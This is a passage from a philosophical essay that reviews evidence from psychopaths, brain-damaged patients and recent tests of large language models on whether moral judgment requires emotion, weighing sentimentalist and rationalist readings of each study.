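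In a second study that year, Blair and his colleagues again found that psychopaths made no significant distinction between moral and conventional transgressions on permissibility or authority. But as Eggers points out, these psychopaths did judge moral transgressions, such as hitting, to be more serious than conventional ones, such as talking in class.

Philosophers drew strong conclusions from these results. Neil Levy wrote in 2007 that, for psychopaths, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking, because they regard all offences as conventional. Blair's results suggest instead that the psychopaths condemned the equivalent of double-parking as firmly as hurting someone. A person who did this sincerely would be absurdly strict, but that wouldn't show that he lacks the concept WRONG. Some people think it is wrong to play cards on a Sunday, whatever the law says, and we don't doubt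 that they are making a moral judgment.

### Rules that forbid what upsets us

Shaun Nichols, who argued that neo-sentimentalists make moral judgment too complicated for children, used Turiel's test to support a simpler theory. He thinks moral judgment depends on a set of rules, which children learn mainly from their parents and others around them, and a set of emotional reactions, such as distress at seeing someone hurt. A rule counts as moral when it forbids something that already upsets us, so a rule against hitting is moral but a rule against pyjamas is not. The emotional reaction isn't enough without a rule, since people are upset by earthquakes but don't think that earthquakes do anything wrong.

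If Nichols is right, people should also treat a rule as more than a convention when it forbids something disgusting. He tested this with a story about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it. Those who were easily disgusted thought it was more serious than others did, and were less likely to think the hosts' permission would make it acceptable.

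Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009, but also asked whether Bill's behaviour had affected anyone badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71 per cent said it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to say the hosts' permission made no difference. Sensitivity to disgust, when measured two weeks before participants heard the story, no longer predicted whether they would think the act wrong without a rule against it. So people may treat a rule as moral because they think breaking it harms someone, not because breaking it disgusts them. That would help Tomas, who can see that an act harms someone without being upset by it.

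Nichols's theory predicts that a person whom nothing has ever upset would treat all rules as conventions, because he could learn the rules but would have no feeling behind them. He would say that hitting is wrong as long as there is a rule against it and fine if the teacher drops the rule. Blair expected psychopaths to answer this way, but they treated both moral and conventional rules as moral. Nichols can explain why they failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but to explain why they treated both as moral, he needs something like Blair's suggestion that they were trying to impress the staff.

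Tomas doesn't fit the prediction either. He would say that blaming the cleaner was wrong even if the landlady had given the lodger permission, because the cleaner could still lose her job. Tomas is imaginary, so his case doesn't refute Nichols, but it shows that Nichols needs a reason to think a real person without feelings couldn't distinguish moral rules from conventions by considering who gets hurt.

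### A version that is harder to fake

In Blair's studies, a psychopath who wanted to seem reformed could condemn every transgression. To prevent this, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the transgressions on a list were moral and half conventional. The offenders had to sort them by considering whether each act would still be wrong without a rule against it. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

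*Psychopaths and blame* objects that telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. It also notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, and suggests clever psychopaths can pick up the patterns in how other people use moral words. They would then be tracking other people's moral judgments without making their own. And although total psychopathy made no difference, offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the checklist did somewhat worse.

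The last point is the study's best evidence for sentimentalists, and the others are weaker. Participants who know that half the acts are moral still have to work out which half. Intelligence predicted performance among the offenders generally, many of whom were not psychopaths. If an intelligent offender with normal feelings does well on the test, we would not infer that he is only copying other people's use of "wrong".

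### Dilemmas about killing one to save five

Other researchers have used dilemmas with no agreed answer, so that a psychopath can't just repeat what everyone says. In the most familiar ones, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. One explanation is that the thought of pushing him is upsetting. If so, psychopaths should be more willing than others to push him.

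Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas of this kind to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. A stressful test significantly raised levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. Yet all three groups answered the dilemmas similarly, and all were less willing to cause harm directly, as in pushing the man, than indirectly. The researchers concluded that judging such dilemmas doesn't depend on emotion, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

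That is a lot to conclude from 14 people, because a study this small could easily miss a real difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which direct harm would benefit others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to cause it, though not by enough to rule out chance. Also, Cima and colleagues asked "Would you do it?", and a man might say he would push the stranger and still think it wrong.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both kinds of question. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say that they *would* sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to say that it was *acceptable*. This is what we should expect if psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care. But it fits less well with the results of Cima and her colleagues, who found no difference in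 what people said they would do.

### What the combined evidence supports

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas, and others asked people which reasons mattered most in deciding, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. None used Turiel's test. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true correlation may be lower than 0.14.

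Even this small correlation may not reflect a problem with moral judgment. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a deficit, so Ruth's utilitarian neighbour would have seemed deficient too. Only 8 of their 27 samples were of offenders or psychiatric patients. The rest were of students and other members of the public, few of whom were likely to be psychopaths.

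Reviews of the literature reached similar conclusions. Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in 2013 that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgments seem subtle, and much smaller than their behaviour would suggest. In 2020, Rasmus Larsen and his colleagues found no consistent, well-replicated evidence of such deficits.

Some studies do find differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harms, such as unknowingly serving a friend poisonous food, more leniently than other offenders did. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopaths don't appreciate what the victim experiences. That may be right, but the psychopaths' verdict isn't obviously wrong. If a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own has done nothing to merit guilt, psychopaths may sometimes judge accidents better than people who are upset by them.

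*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits were more strongly related to people's judgments about frightening someone than to their judgments about physically hurting someone. People with more of these traits also reported feeling less fear. If you are rarely afraid, you may not see how bad it is to frighten someone else. A sentimentalist can count this as evidence that feeling helps us recognize wrongs, but a rationalist can say that such people underestimate the harm, much as someone who never gets seasick might not see why it is unkind to take a friend who does sailing.

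### Whether psychopaths lack the concept

There are three main explanations of what is wrong with psychopaths' moral judgment, if anything is. Prinz thinks they don't have ordinary moral concepts, because they lack the emotions that make up those concepts. When a psychopath says that stealing is wrong, Prinz would say that he is using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong.

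Prinz relied on Blair's results, which later studies have made much less secure. His explanation also implies that psychopaths have no moral standards of their own to compare with other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers asked some American adults whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with a different understanding of what society condemns and also with different personal standards. If people with many psychopathic traits used "wrong" only to report what society thinks, their own standards should have matched what they took society's to be. But Prinz could answer that these people were not diagnosed psychopaths, and that "I find it acceptable" may only mean "I don't mind it".

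Victor Kumar took a position between Prinz's and the view that psychopaths judge normally. He argued in 2016 that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make what he called "proto moral judgments". His view fits the evidence better than Prinz's. It also allows that a psychopath can think that stealing is wrong, since people can think with concepts they only partly understand.

### Knowing and not caring

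Cima and her colleagues propose that psychopaths have moral concepts but are not moved by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a phrase from Adina Roskies to describe psychopaths as apparent "walking counterexamples" to motivational internalism, since they seem to be real people who judge that an act is wrong but have no motivation to avoid it. They would be like Patrick, who agreed that he ought to help but couldn't be bothered.

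But internalism requires only that a moral judgment carry *some* motivation, which other motives can outweigh. Psychopaths are impulsive, so one who robs a friend might have felt a slight reluctance that he hardly noticed. The robbery alone doesn't show that he had no motive against it.

*Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* gives some support to the view that psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care. One group of people rated how guilty they would feel about various acts, and another group of 32 judged how wrong the acts were. Psychopathic traits in the second group had no significant association with these judgments. The group was small, and its members' traits varied within a fairly ordinary range, so the result is only weak evidence about people with a severe lack of guilt. But it suggests that moderate differences in how cold people are need not change what they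 think is wrong.

On the current evidence, this explanation seems better than Prinz's, but it doesn't refute him. A sentimentalist can say that psychopaths feel enough to have moral concepts but too little to act on them. To rule this out, researchers would need to study people with no moral feelings at all, and psychopaths have some.

### Faulty reasoning

Rationalists have offered a third explanation, that psychopaths go wrong because they reason badly. Malatesti describes the debate over what moral understanding psychopaths lack as polarized between rationalists and sentimentalists. In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that psychopaths are not properly concerned with whether there are reasons for what they do. She compared them with autistic people, who she thought often lack empathy but can be deeply conscientious. Autistic children also distinguish moral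 from conventional rules on Turiel's test.

Kennett's comparison shows that someone can be a moral judge without being good at sensing how other people feel. But someone who is bad at this can still be moved by other people's feelings. A man who fails to notice that his sister is upset may be very sorry when she tells him, whereas a psychopath may notice at once and not mind. So autistic people may have the feelings that sentimentalists consider necessary, even if they sometimes don't realize that a situation calls for them.

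Heidi Maibom argued in "Moral Unreason" (2005) that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning, because they overlook what they need to do to achieve their own aims and persist with plans that are clearly failing. In one experiment, prisoners played a card game in which winning became less and less likely. The psychopaths kept playing longer than the others and lost more money. Someone who reasons this badly about his own interests may also struggle to consider whether everyone could act as he does, which is what Kant thought moral judgment required.

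But the emotional deficit might itself cause the bad reasoning. Most people stop playing because they become anxious about losing, and psychopaths may continue because they don't. So a sentimentalist can accept Maibom's evidence and use it to support sentimentalism. Bad reasoning also doesn't easily explain why a psychopath who understands that talking in class hurts nobody would think it wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

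If Kennett or Maibom is right, though, psychopaths provide no evidence against the possibility of a moral judge like Tomas. Tomas is very concerned with reasons, and he would leave the card game as soon as he saw that the odds had turned against him.

### Doubts about the test itself

Two assumptions we have made so far are doubtful: that people who distinguish moral from conventional rules have moral concepts, and that people who don't may lack them.

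Eggers argues that it may be incoherent to use the test to show that psychopaths make no moral judgments. If someone says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, he seems to be making a moral judgment about hitting in those circumstances. Blair's psychopaths made many statements of this kind. To conclude from their answers that they can't make moral judgments, we would have to assume that the answers weren't moral judgments, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

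Ordinary adults don't always give the expected answers either. Most studies have used mild playground examples. Studies by Daniel Kelly and colleagues in 2007 and Daniel Fessler and colleagues in 2015 asked about acts like whipping, slavery and wife-beating, and the answers often didn't fit Turiel's pattern. In Fessler's study, people thought harmful acts were less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Critics have challenged the methods of both studies. But if someone thinks whipping a sailor is wrong now but was less wrong three hundred years ago, it would be strange to deny that the first judgment is moral.

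David Shoemaker drew attention to a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which children failed to distinguish moral from conventional rules when they saw the examples of each as equally serious. This suggests that Turiel's test may partly measure whether people can tell bad acts from trivial ones, which Blair's second group of psychopaths could do.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that someone has the concept WRONG. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that many concepts are independent of authority in one sense, because whether they apply to something depends on other facts about it. A teacher can't make a wet playground dry by announcing that it is. A child who knows that pushing people off swings hurts them can see that it would still hurt if the teacher allowed it. Petra doesn't care whether people get hurt, but she could work this out too, and could sort all the examples correctly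 by asking which acts would hurt someone if there were no rules.

The authority question resembles the better test that separated Tomas from Petra, which was whether someone can think that everybody is mistaken. A psychopath who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it disagrees with an imaginary teacher, but he may say so only because he knows that everyone outside the school condemns hitting. To find out whether he is making his own judgment, an interviewer could describe a cruelty that a whole society accepts and ask whether the society might be wrong.

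## Adults who lose emotional responses to brain damage

Psychopaths' feelings for others are weak from childhood, so they can't show what happens to someone who learned right and wrong with ordinary feelings and then lost them. A better case is a patient known as E.V.R., who was happily married and successful in his profession until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. Afterwards he divorced twice and bankrupted himself in business ventures. The neurologist Antonio Damasio called people like him "acquired sociopaths".

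Adults who lose emotional responses to brain damage usually have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. It connects to deeper brain regions that produce the bodily responses in emotion, such as sweating and a racing heart.

A sentimentalist might think that people need feelings only to *acquire* the concept WRONG, or that they also need them to *keep* it. On the first view, feelings are like the stabilisers a child needs to learn to ride a bicycle but not to keep riding. Tomas has never had feelings, so he would lack the concept on either view. The magistrate who falls ill after twenty years on the bench would lose it only if people need feelings to keep it.

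### What the patients stop feeling

Emotion makes people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically to social stimuli* (Damasio, Tranel and Damasio, 1990) reports that the skin of patients with frontal damage did not respond normally to socially meaningful stimuli, though it did to a loud noise. For the social stimuli, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa typically used pictures of disasters, mutilated bodies and nudes.

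The patients also fail to react in advance to bad outcomes. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared 7 patients with 12 healthy people in a gambling game. Players draw cards from several packs, and the packs with the biggest prizes lose money in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat before they draw from a bad pack, and they learn to avoid it. The patients don't sweat beforehand and keep drawing from the bad packs, though they do react when they win or lose.

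These patients haven't lost all emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. The patients turned down unfair offers more often than other people did. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that reduced emotion can't fully explain their behaviour. The patients seem to feel little compassion, shame or guilt but can still be furious when somebody treats them badly, much like Hume's cold person. Prinz thinks moral disapproval requires dispositions to feel both guilt and anger, so on his theory they have lost only part of what it requires.

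### Fifty dilemmas

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six patients with prefrontal damage acquired in adulthood, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Using interviews and family reports, a clinician had rated five of the six patients as having severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as less badly affected. The six patients' intelligence was generally normal.

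The patients gave much the same answers as everyone else in the 18 scenarios with no moral content and the 11 in which any harm was indirect, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 scenarios involved direct harm. In eight of these, almost everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. For example, they would not abandon a baby just to avoid looking after it, and neither would any of the patients. The remaining 13 posed harder questions, such as whether to smother your own baby to save a number of people. Here the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for healthy people and 5.4 times those for people with other brain damage.

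The sample of six patients was small, and their difference from healthy people on the hard dilemmas was barely statistically significant. Koenigs and colleagues also asked "Would you …?", as Cima and colleagues later asked psychopaths, so some patients may have predicted what they would do rather than judged what was right. But the finding fits other evidence. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, while these patients show no such response before endorsing it.

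Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When the rules conflict, the patients lack the strong aversion to smothering the baby that most people feel and that settles the matter for many of them. On this explanation, emotion helps determine which verdict people reach in hard cases, but it doesn't follow that the patients lack the concept WRONG. Ruth's utilitarian neighbour has the concept, and she would also approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

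In 2005, Mario Mendez and colleagues studied people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal lobes and often makes people indifferent to others. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, these patients are also more likely to endorse harming one person directly to save several. Prinz cites the 2005 study as evidence that people who lack certain emotions cannot make moral judgments. But as Eggers notes, Mendez and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They described how the patients' moral judgments differed from other people's.

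*Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) compared nine patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, seven with other brain damage and eight healthy people. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge an act by its outcome and give too little weight to intent. If a cook tries to poison a guest but picks up the sugar by mistake, they may see little wrong with it because the guest is unharmed. Such a verdict on an ordinary case is more worrying, and much stranger, than a utilitarian's answer to a hard dilemma.

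A sentimentalist could say that the patients fail to see that the attempt is wrong because the thought of it doesn't horrify them. But *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, suggests that they also have trouble taking account of anything beyond what they currently perceive, including other people's intentions. If so, a rationalist can attribute their mistake to problems with their thinking as much as to problems with their feelings.

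### Damage in infancy

If people need feelings to acquire moral concepts, brain damage in infancy should do more harm than brain damage in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months and a 23-year-old man who had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both came from stable homes and had well-adjusted siblings, but they lied, stole and were sometimes violent, and neither showed guilt afterwards. The woman hardly responded to punishment even at age three.

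Both scored normally on intelligence tests but reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, mainly considering how to avoid punishment. The researchers had also studied more than 25 people injured as adults. Those patients could usually explain what was socially acceptable when asked in a laboratory, and they generally didn't steal or attack people.

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) later found a similar contrast in *Arrested development*. People who had suffered damage to this region while growing up were unusually willing to endorse breaking rules for their own benefit, while patients injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

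Eggers considers the 1999 study the best evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, but he doesn't find it convincing. It included only two patients, and they also struggled with tasks that required planning several steps ahead or learning from feedback. Those difficulties, rather than a lack of emotion, may explain why they failed to learn morality.

Their scores are also weaker evidence of a missing concept than they may seem. The researchers describe the patients' moral reasoning as typical of ten-year-olds, and a ten-year-old can think that stealing is wrong. So feelings may be important for developing a mature moral outlook in the usual way, through praise, punishment and other people's distress. Tomas learned instead by watching what people condemn and listening to their reasons, and two patients who had trouble learning from experience don't show that this is impossible.

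### Roskies's argument against internalism

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational* (2003), Adina Roskies used patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood to argue against motivational internalism. She said that if internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate psychologically normal people, hardly anyone would disagree. The more interesting claim, that a moral judgment *necessarily* brings some motivation, is false on her view because these patients have normal moral beliefs and sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things, yet aren't inclined to do them.

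Brink's amoralist was imaginary, so internalists could question whether such a person was possible. Roskies describes real patients who were moved by their moral beliefs before their brain damage, which makes it harder to claim that they never understood what they were saying.

Internalists can reply that some motivation remains. The missing skin response is only indirect evidence of missing motivation. A patient who shows no response before drawing from a losing pack presumably still wants to keep his money, so he may also still want to keep his promises and just be bad at acting on what he wants.

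Stephanie Leary's *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) also disputes Roskies's use of the neuropsychological evidence. An internalist might add that the patients' moral judgments are impaired, and so bring too little motivation to compete with other desires. This would fit the patients' disorganized lives quite well, but it risks letting internalists always claim that some undetectable motivation was present. They could reduce this risk by saying what would count against their view. Suppose a patient has to press one of two buttons, equally easy to reach, and one of them sends a meal to a hungry child. If he says that he ought to press that one, understands what it does and still chooses at random, it would be hard to maintain that his judgment moves him.

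### Whether the patients believe what they say

Michael Cholbi defended internalism in 2006 by denying that the patients have the moral beliefs they express. He accepted that they understand moral concepts and reason well, and that they aren't motivated. But people can reason about what follows from a claim without believing it, as when an atheist explains what God would want if God existed.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that the patients do more than draw conditional inferences. Someone with no view about slavery could infer that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them, but she couldn't tell from that conditional alone whether selling people *is* wrong. The patients answer such questions as other people do. Cholbi could say that they only suppose that slavery is wrong, but he would then need to explain why their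 old belief became a supposition that plays the same role in their reasoning.

Cholbi also argued that people who believe something typically act as though it were true, but the patients don't. Roskies answered that if "typically" means "always", Cholbi is assuming internalism, and if it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions.

Cholbi finally argued that the patients are bad at understanding other people's minds and so may be wrong about their own. Roskies pointed out that they mostly have trouble with emotions. They miss the embarrassment in a social blunder, for example, but pass the standard test of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. So there is little reason to distrust what they say they believe.

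Many people might still side with Cholbi. In a small unpublished study, Prinz asked twenty students about Frank, who insists that smoking marijuana is wrong. Frank feels no anger or disgust when his friends smoke it, and no shame when he smokes it himself. Nearly 90 per cent thought Frank really considered it acceptable. But Frank has no brain injury, so hypocrisy is the obvious explanation. If the students had learned that he had condemned marijuana for years, had felt ashamed whenever he smoked it, and lost the shame after an operation, they might have been more inclined to believe him.

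Roskies has the stronger argument here, but later evidence makes it harder to say that the patients' moral beliefs are normal. Their responses to the hard dilemmas and the failed poisoning suggest that some of their judgments change when their feelings do. An internalist might say that this is what internalism predicts, since a patient who no longer minds smothering the baby also no longer thinks it wrong. But that doesn't explain a patient who says he ought to repay his brother and is wholly unmoved, even if he would also answer a question about smothering babies unusually.

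### A concept left over from earlier feeling

Roskies explains the difference between early and late damage by proposing that people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares it to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. Someone with a damaged hippocampus may forget this morning's conversation but still know who he is and where he grew up. We don't doubt that he believes these things just because he couldn't learn them now.

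A sentimentalist can accept this and say that the patients' concept is a kind of memory of earlier feeling. Hume could explain this easily, since on his theory an idea copies an impression the thinker has had, even if she can no longer have it. The magistrate has felt disapproval thousands of times, so she can still have the idea of it after she falls ill. Prinz would find this harder to explain, because if the concept *is* a disposition to feel, remembering her anger can't preserve it.

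Memories of particular occasions are not enough to explain how these patients still make moral judgments. Suppose a patient lost her emotional responses in 1985, and someone now asks her whether it is wrong to post a former lover's private photographs online. She never felt anything about this, but she may well say that it is wrong because it humiliates someone who trusted you. Koenigs's patients had presumably never considered most of the dilemmas they heard, yet they gave the usual answers to most of them. So these patients must retain general rules and the ability to apply them to new cases, as Adam Smith's account would suggest.

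But Tomas has rules and the ability to extend them. Suppose he and the magistrate now give the same verdict on the photographs for the same reasons, and neither feels anything. They differ only in how they came to be like this. A sentimentalist can say that this history matters, as it does with money. A perfect forgery of a twenty-pound note isn't worth twenty pounds, because it didn't come from the Bank of England.

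This view is possible, and it explains why someone like the magistrate would seem a clearer case of a moral judge than Tomas. But it concedes a lot, because feelings no longer play any role in the magistrate's thinking that is missing from Tomas's. Tomas's use of "wrong" can also be traced back to feelings, though they are Ruth's rather than his own.

### From necessary and sufficient to identical

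Prinz and another philosopher, Hanno Sauer, use patients like these in a more ambitious argument. Sauer thinks moral judgments are "educated intuitions", emotional responses that a person would endorse on reflection if she were fully informed and rational. Eggers reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgment.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgment.
3. If emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, moral judgments consist of emotions.
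4. So moral judgments consist of emotions.

Eggers rejects every premise, including the claim that moral judgment requires emotions. He argues that researchers often confuse what people do with what they judge. A patient who ruins his family may still think that he shouldn't. Psychopaths, people with frontotemporal dementia and patients with frontal damage all say things that look very much like moral judgments, and Blair's results don't show that they aren't. Even if people did need emotions to make moral judgments, the reason might be that those who never feel much have trouble understanding what hurts others. A sensible rationalist would expect such people to misapply rules against harm.

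On a strong reading of the claim that emotions are sufficient for moral judgment, anyone who has certain emotions is making a moral judgment. Prinz's main evidence for this is Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding". Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex using two kinds of contraception. Many students condemned it and still insisted it was wrong when they could not defend their view against the interviewer's objections. Prinz concludes that their feelings were enough to produce the judgment without reasons.

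Eggers doubts that these students had run out of reasons. One student, when told that Julie couldn't get pregnant, answered that the safest sex was abstinence, which suggests that the student still thought there was a risk. Others may have stuck to their answers because they felt foolish or tricked. Haidt's team also recorded only what students said when asked for a verdict. They didn't test whether a student could feel disgusted before that without having judged anything. If a student could, disgust isn't sufficient for moral judgment.

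Prinz and Sauer often rely on a weaker claim, that emotions can *change* moral judgments. Eggers grants this for the sake of argument, despite the failed replications. But it doesn't show that emotions are sufficient for moral judgment, because something can change a judgment without being part of it, as alcohol can.

Eggers thinks that even if emotions were necessary for moral judgment and could change people's judgments, it would not follow that moral judgments are emotions, because an emotion that causes a judgment is distinct from it. The two kinds of evidence also concern different emotions. Brain damage and psychopathy mainly reduce compassion and guilt, whereas the experiments on changing people's judgments mostly produced disgust, anger or happiness. In Prinz's own studies, anger made people harsher about crimes against persons and disgust made them harsher about "unnatural" acts,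 while happiness affected only positive judgments. Prinz would therefore need to explain why such different feelings all count as moral judgments, and why most instances of disgust, anger and happiness do not.

### The best explanation

Prinz offers his conclusion only as the best explanation of the evidence. Brain scans show activity in regions associated with emotion when people make moral judgments, changing people's emotions seems to change their judgments, and people with weakened emotions judge abnormally. He thinks that if moral judgments were made of something other than emotion, somebody should have found a clear example of one without it.

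This answers some of Eggers's objections. Suppose an irritating noise makes Ruth judge a burglar more harshly. Prinz can say that the noise irritated her, that her irritation turned into anger at the burglar, and that this anger was the judgment. The irritation would then be distinct from the judgment it caused, though both would be emotions. But as Eggers points out, emotions affect beliefs too. A frightened passenger may overestimate the chance of a crash, and her estimate is still a belief. So the experiments are consistent with moral judgments being either emotions or beliefs.

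Eggers suggests that moral judgments are beliefs about which emotions or desires would be justified. Many philosophers would call this neo-sentimentalism, but he calls it rationalism, because the judgment itself is a belief. People use their feelings as evidence for such beliefs, which explains why changing the feelings can change the verdict. Patients who lose this source of evidence should still get obvious cases right, because they have other evidence, but should do worse or answer differently in difficult cases. Koenigs and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

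Prinz explains their results differently. He notes that the patients still have strong positive emotions and seek rewards without being put off by the drawbacks. Perhaps they are eager to save five people and feel too little aversion to killing one. That could explain why they would smother the baby. But they all refused to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, an option that should tempt someone who ignores drawbacks. Prinz would have to say that they still feel enough aversion to give the usual answer in easy cases.

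Perhaps it does, since nobody has measured exactly how much these patients still feel. *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments*, a review of the wider evidence, concludes that emotions and moral judgments often occur together but finds little evidence that emotions directly cause or make up the judgments. Prinz acknowledges that no known illness removes every emotion and leaves a person able to function, so doctors are unlikely to meet anyone quite like Tomas.

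## Language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned what to call wrong from what people have written, whereas Tomas learned it by watching what other people condemn. The models are also real, unlike Tomas and the Vulcans, so researchers can test them on thousands of cases.

A language model takes a piece of text and outputs a likely next word or part of a word. In training, a program compares the model's output with the word that came next in a real text and adjusts the model to bring its output closer to that word. Developers usually then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If Ruth typed in the story of the lodger, a current model would very probably answer that he did wrong and mention the cleaner. Researchers dispute whether such systems have feelings, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the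 age of Large Language Models*, treat it as an open question whether AI systems have the capacities people attribute to them. Let us assume for the argument that language models have no affect.

Even then, a language model differs from Tomas, who sees the people he talks about, lives among them and keeps to a policy of not stealing. A model trained only on text has never seen a landlady or paid rent, so if it lacks the concept WRONG, its lack of feeling may not be the reason.

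### Twenty-two models and 132 people

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, with the question worded in different ways and the options in different orders. Nineteen of the models usually followed the rule.

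The researchers then altered the dilemmas by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. They categorised the answers to each dilemma as mostly for breaking the rule, mostly for keeping it, or divided. The best-matching models from six providers gave answers in the same category as people's on 35 to 65 per cent of the dilemmas. People's answers changed most when the victim was someone close (12 points) and least when the description spelled out the benefits (8 points), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. A model could also match people's original answers without changing its own when people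 changed theirs. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people most often and OpenHermes least often, but OpenHermes's answers followed people's more closely when the suffering became vivid.

This doesn't disqualify the models, though sentimentalists might expect it of a judge who can count the lives saved but is not moved by screams. On average the models did respond to vivid suffering, and Ruth's utilitarian neighbour, who certainly has the concept WRONG, also cares most about the benefits. The moderate agreement doesn't disqualify the models either. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas with no obvious answer, and Ruth herself might match the majority on little more than half of them. The study's options were actions, such as "I kill the leader", so it has the same weakness as those that asked psychopaths and brain-damaged patients what they would do rather than what was wrong.

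Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a model has the concept, since Petra could get full marks by predicting what people will say.

### Joy, remorse and a purebred puppy

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether emotional words change a model's verdicts. They took 4,678 situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added an emotion to each. For example, a narrator who bought a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter did so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

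Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them, but the size of the effect varied widely. In a small model, Qwen-3-8B, positive emotions raised the average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. In GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, the changes were only 0.12 and 0.24.

A second set of 1,008 cases came in groups of four, each with two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group, which should not change which ones are more reasonable. But when the emotion was negative, the small model Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of the groups, and GPT-5.1 did so in 3 per cent.

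This study tests whether a model can tell a reason from an emotional word. If a person reversed one in five of these comparisons because a speaker sounded sad, we would doubt that he was considering the reasons at all. The more capable models rarely reversed a comparison on that basis. However, the results can't show whether a judge needs feelings, because the emotion in the study is the narrator's, not the judge's. In Wheatley and Haidt's experiment, by contrast, the volunteers themselves felt the disgust.

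Saim and Jiang suggest that models may have learned to associate emotional words with moral verdicts from the people who wrote their training texts. This might also explain why remorse raised the ratings, although it is a negative emotion, while relief tended to lower them. People more readily forgive someone who is sorry, and relief can suggest that the narrator knew she was doing something wrong. Tomas could take a stranger's remorse into account for the same reason, without feeling any himself.

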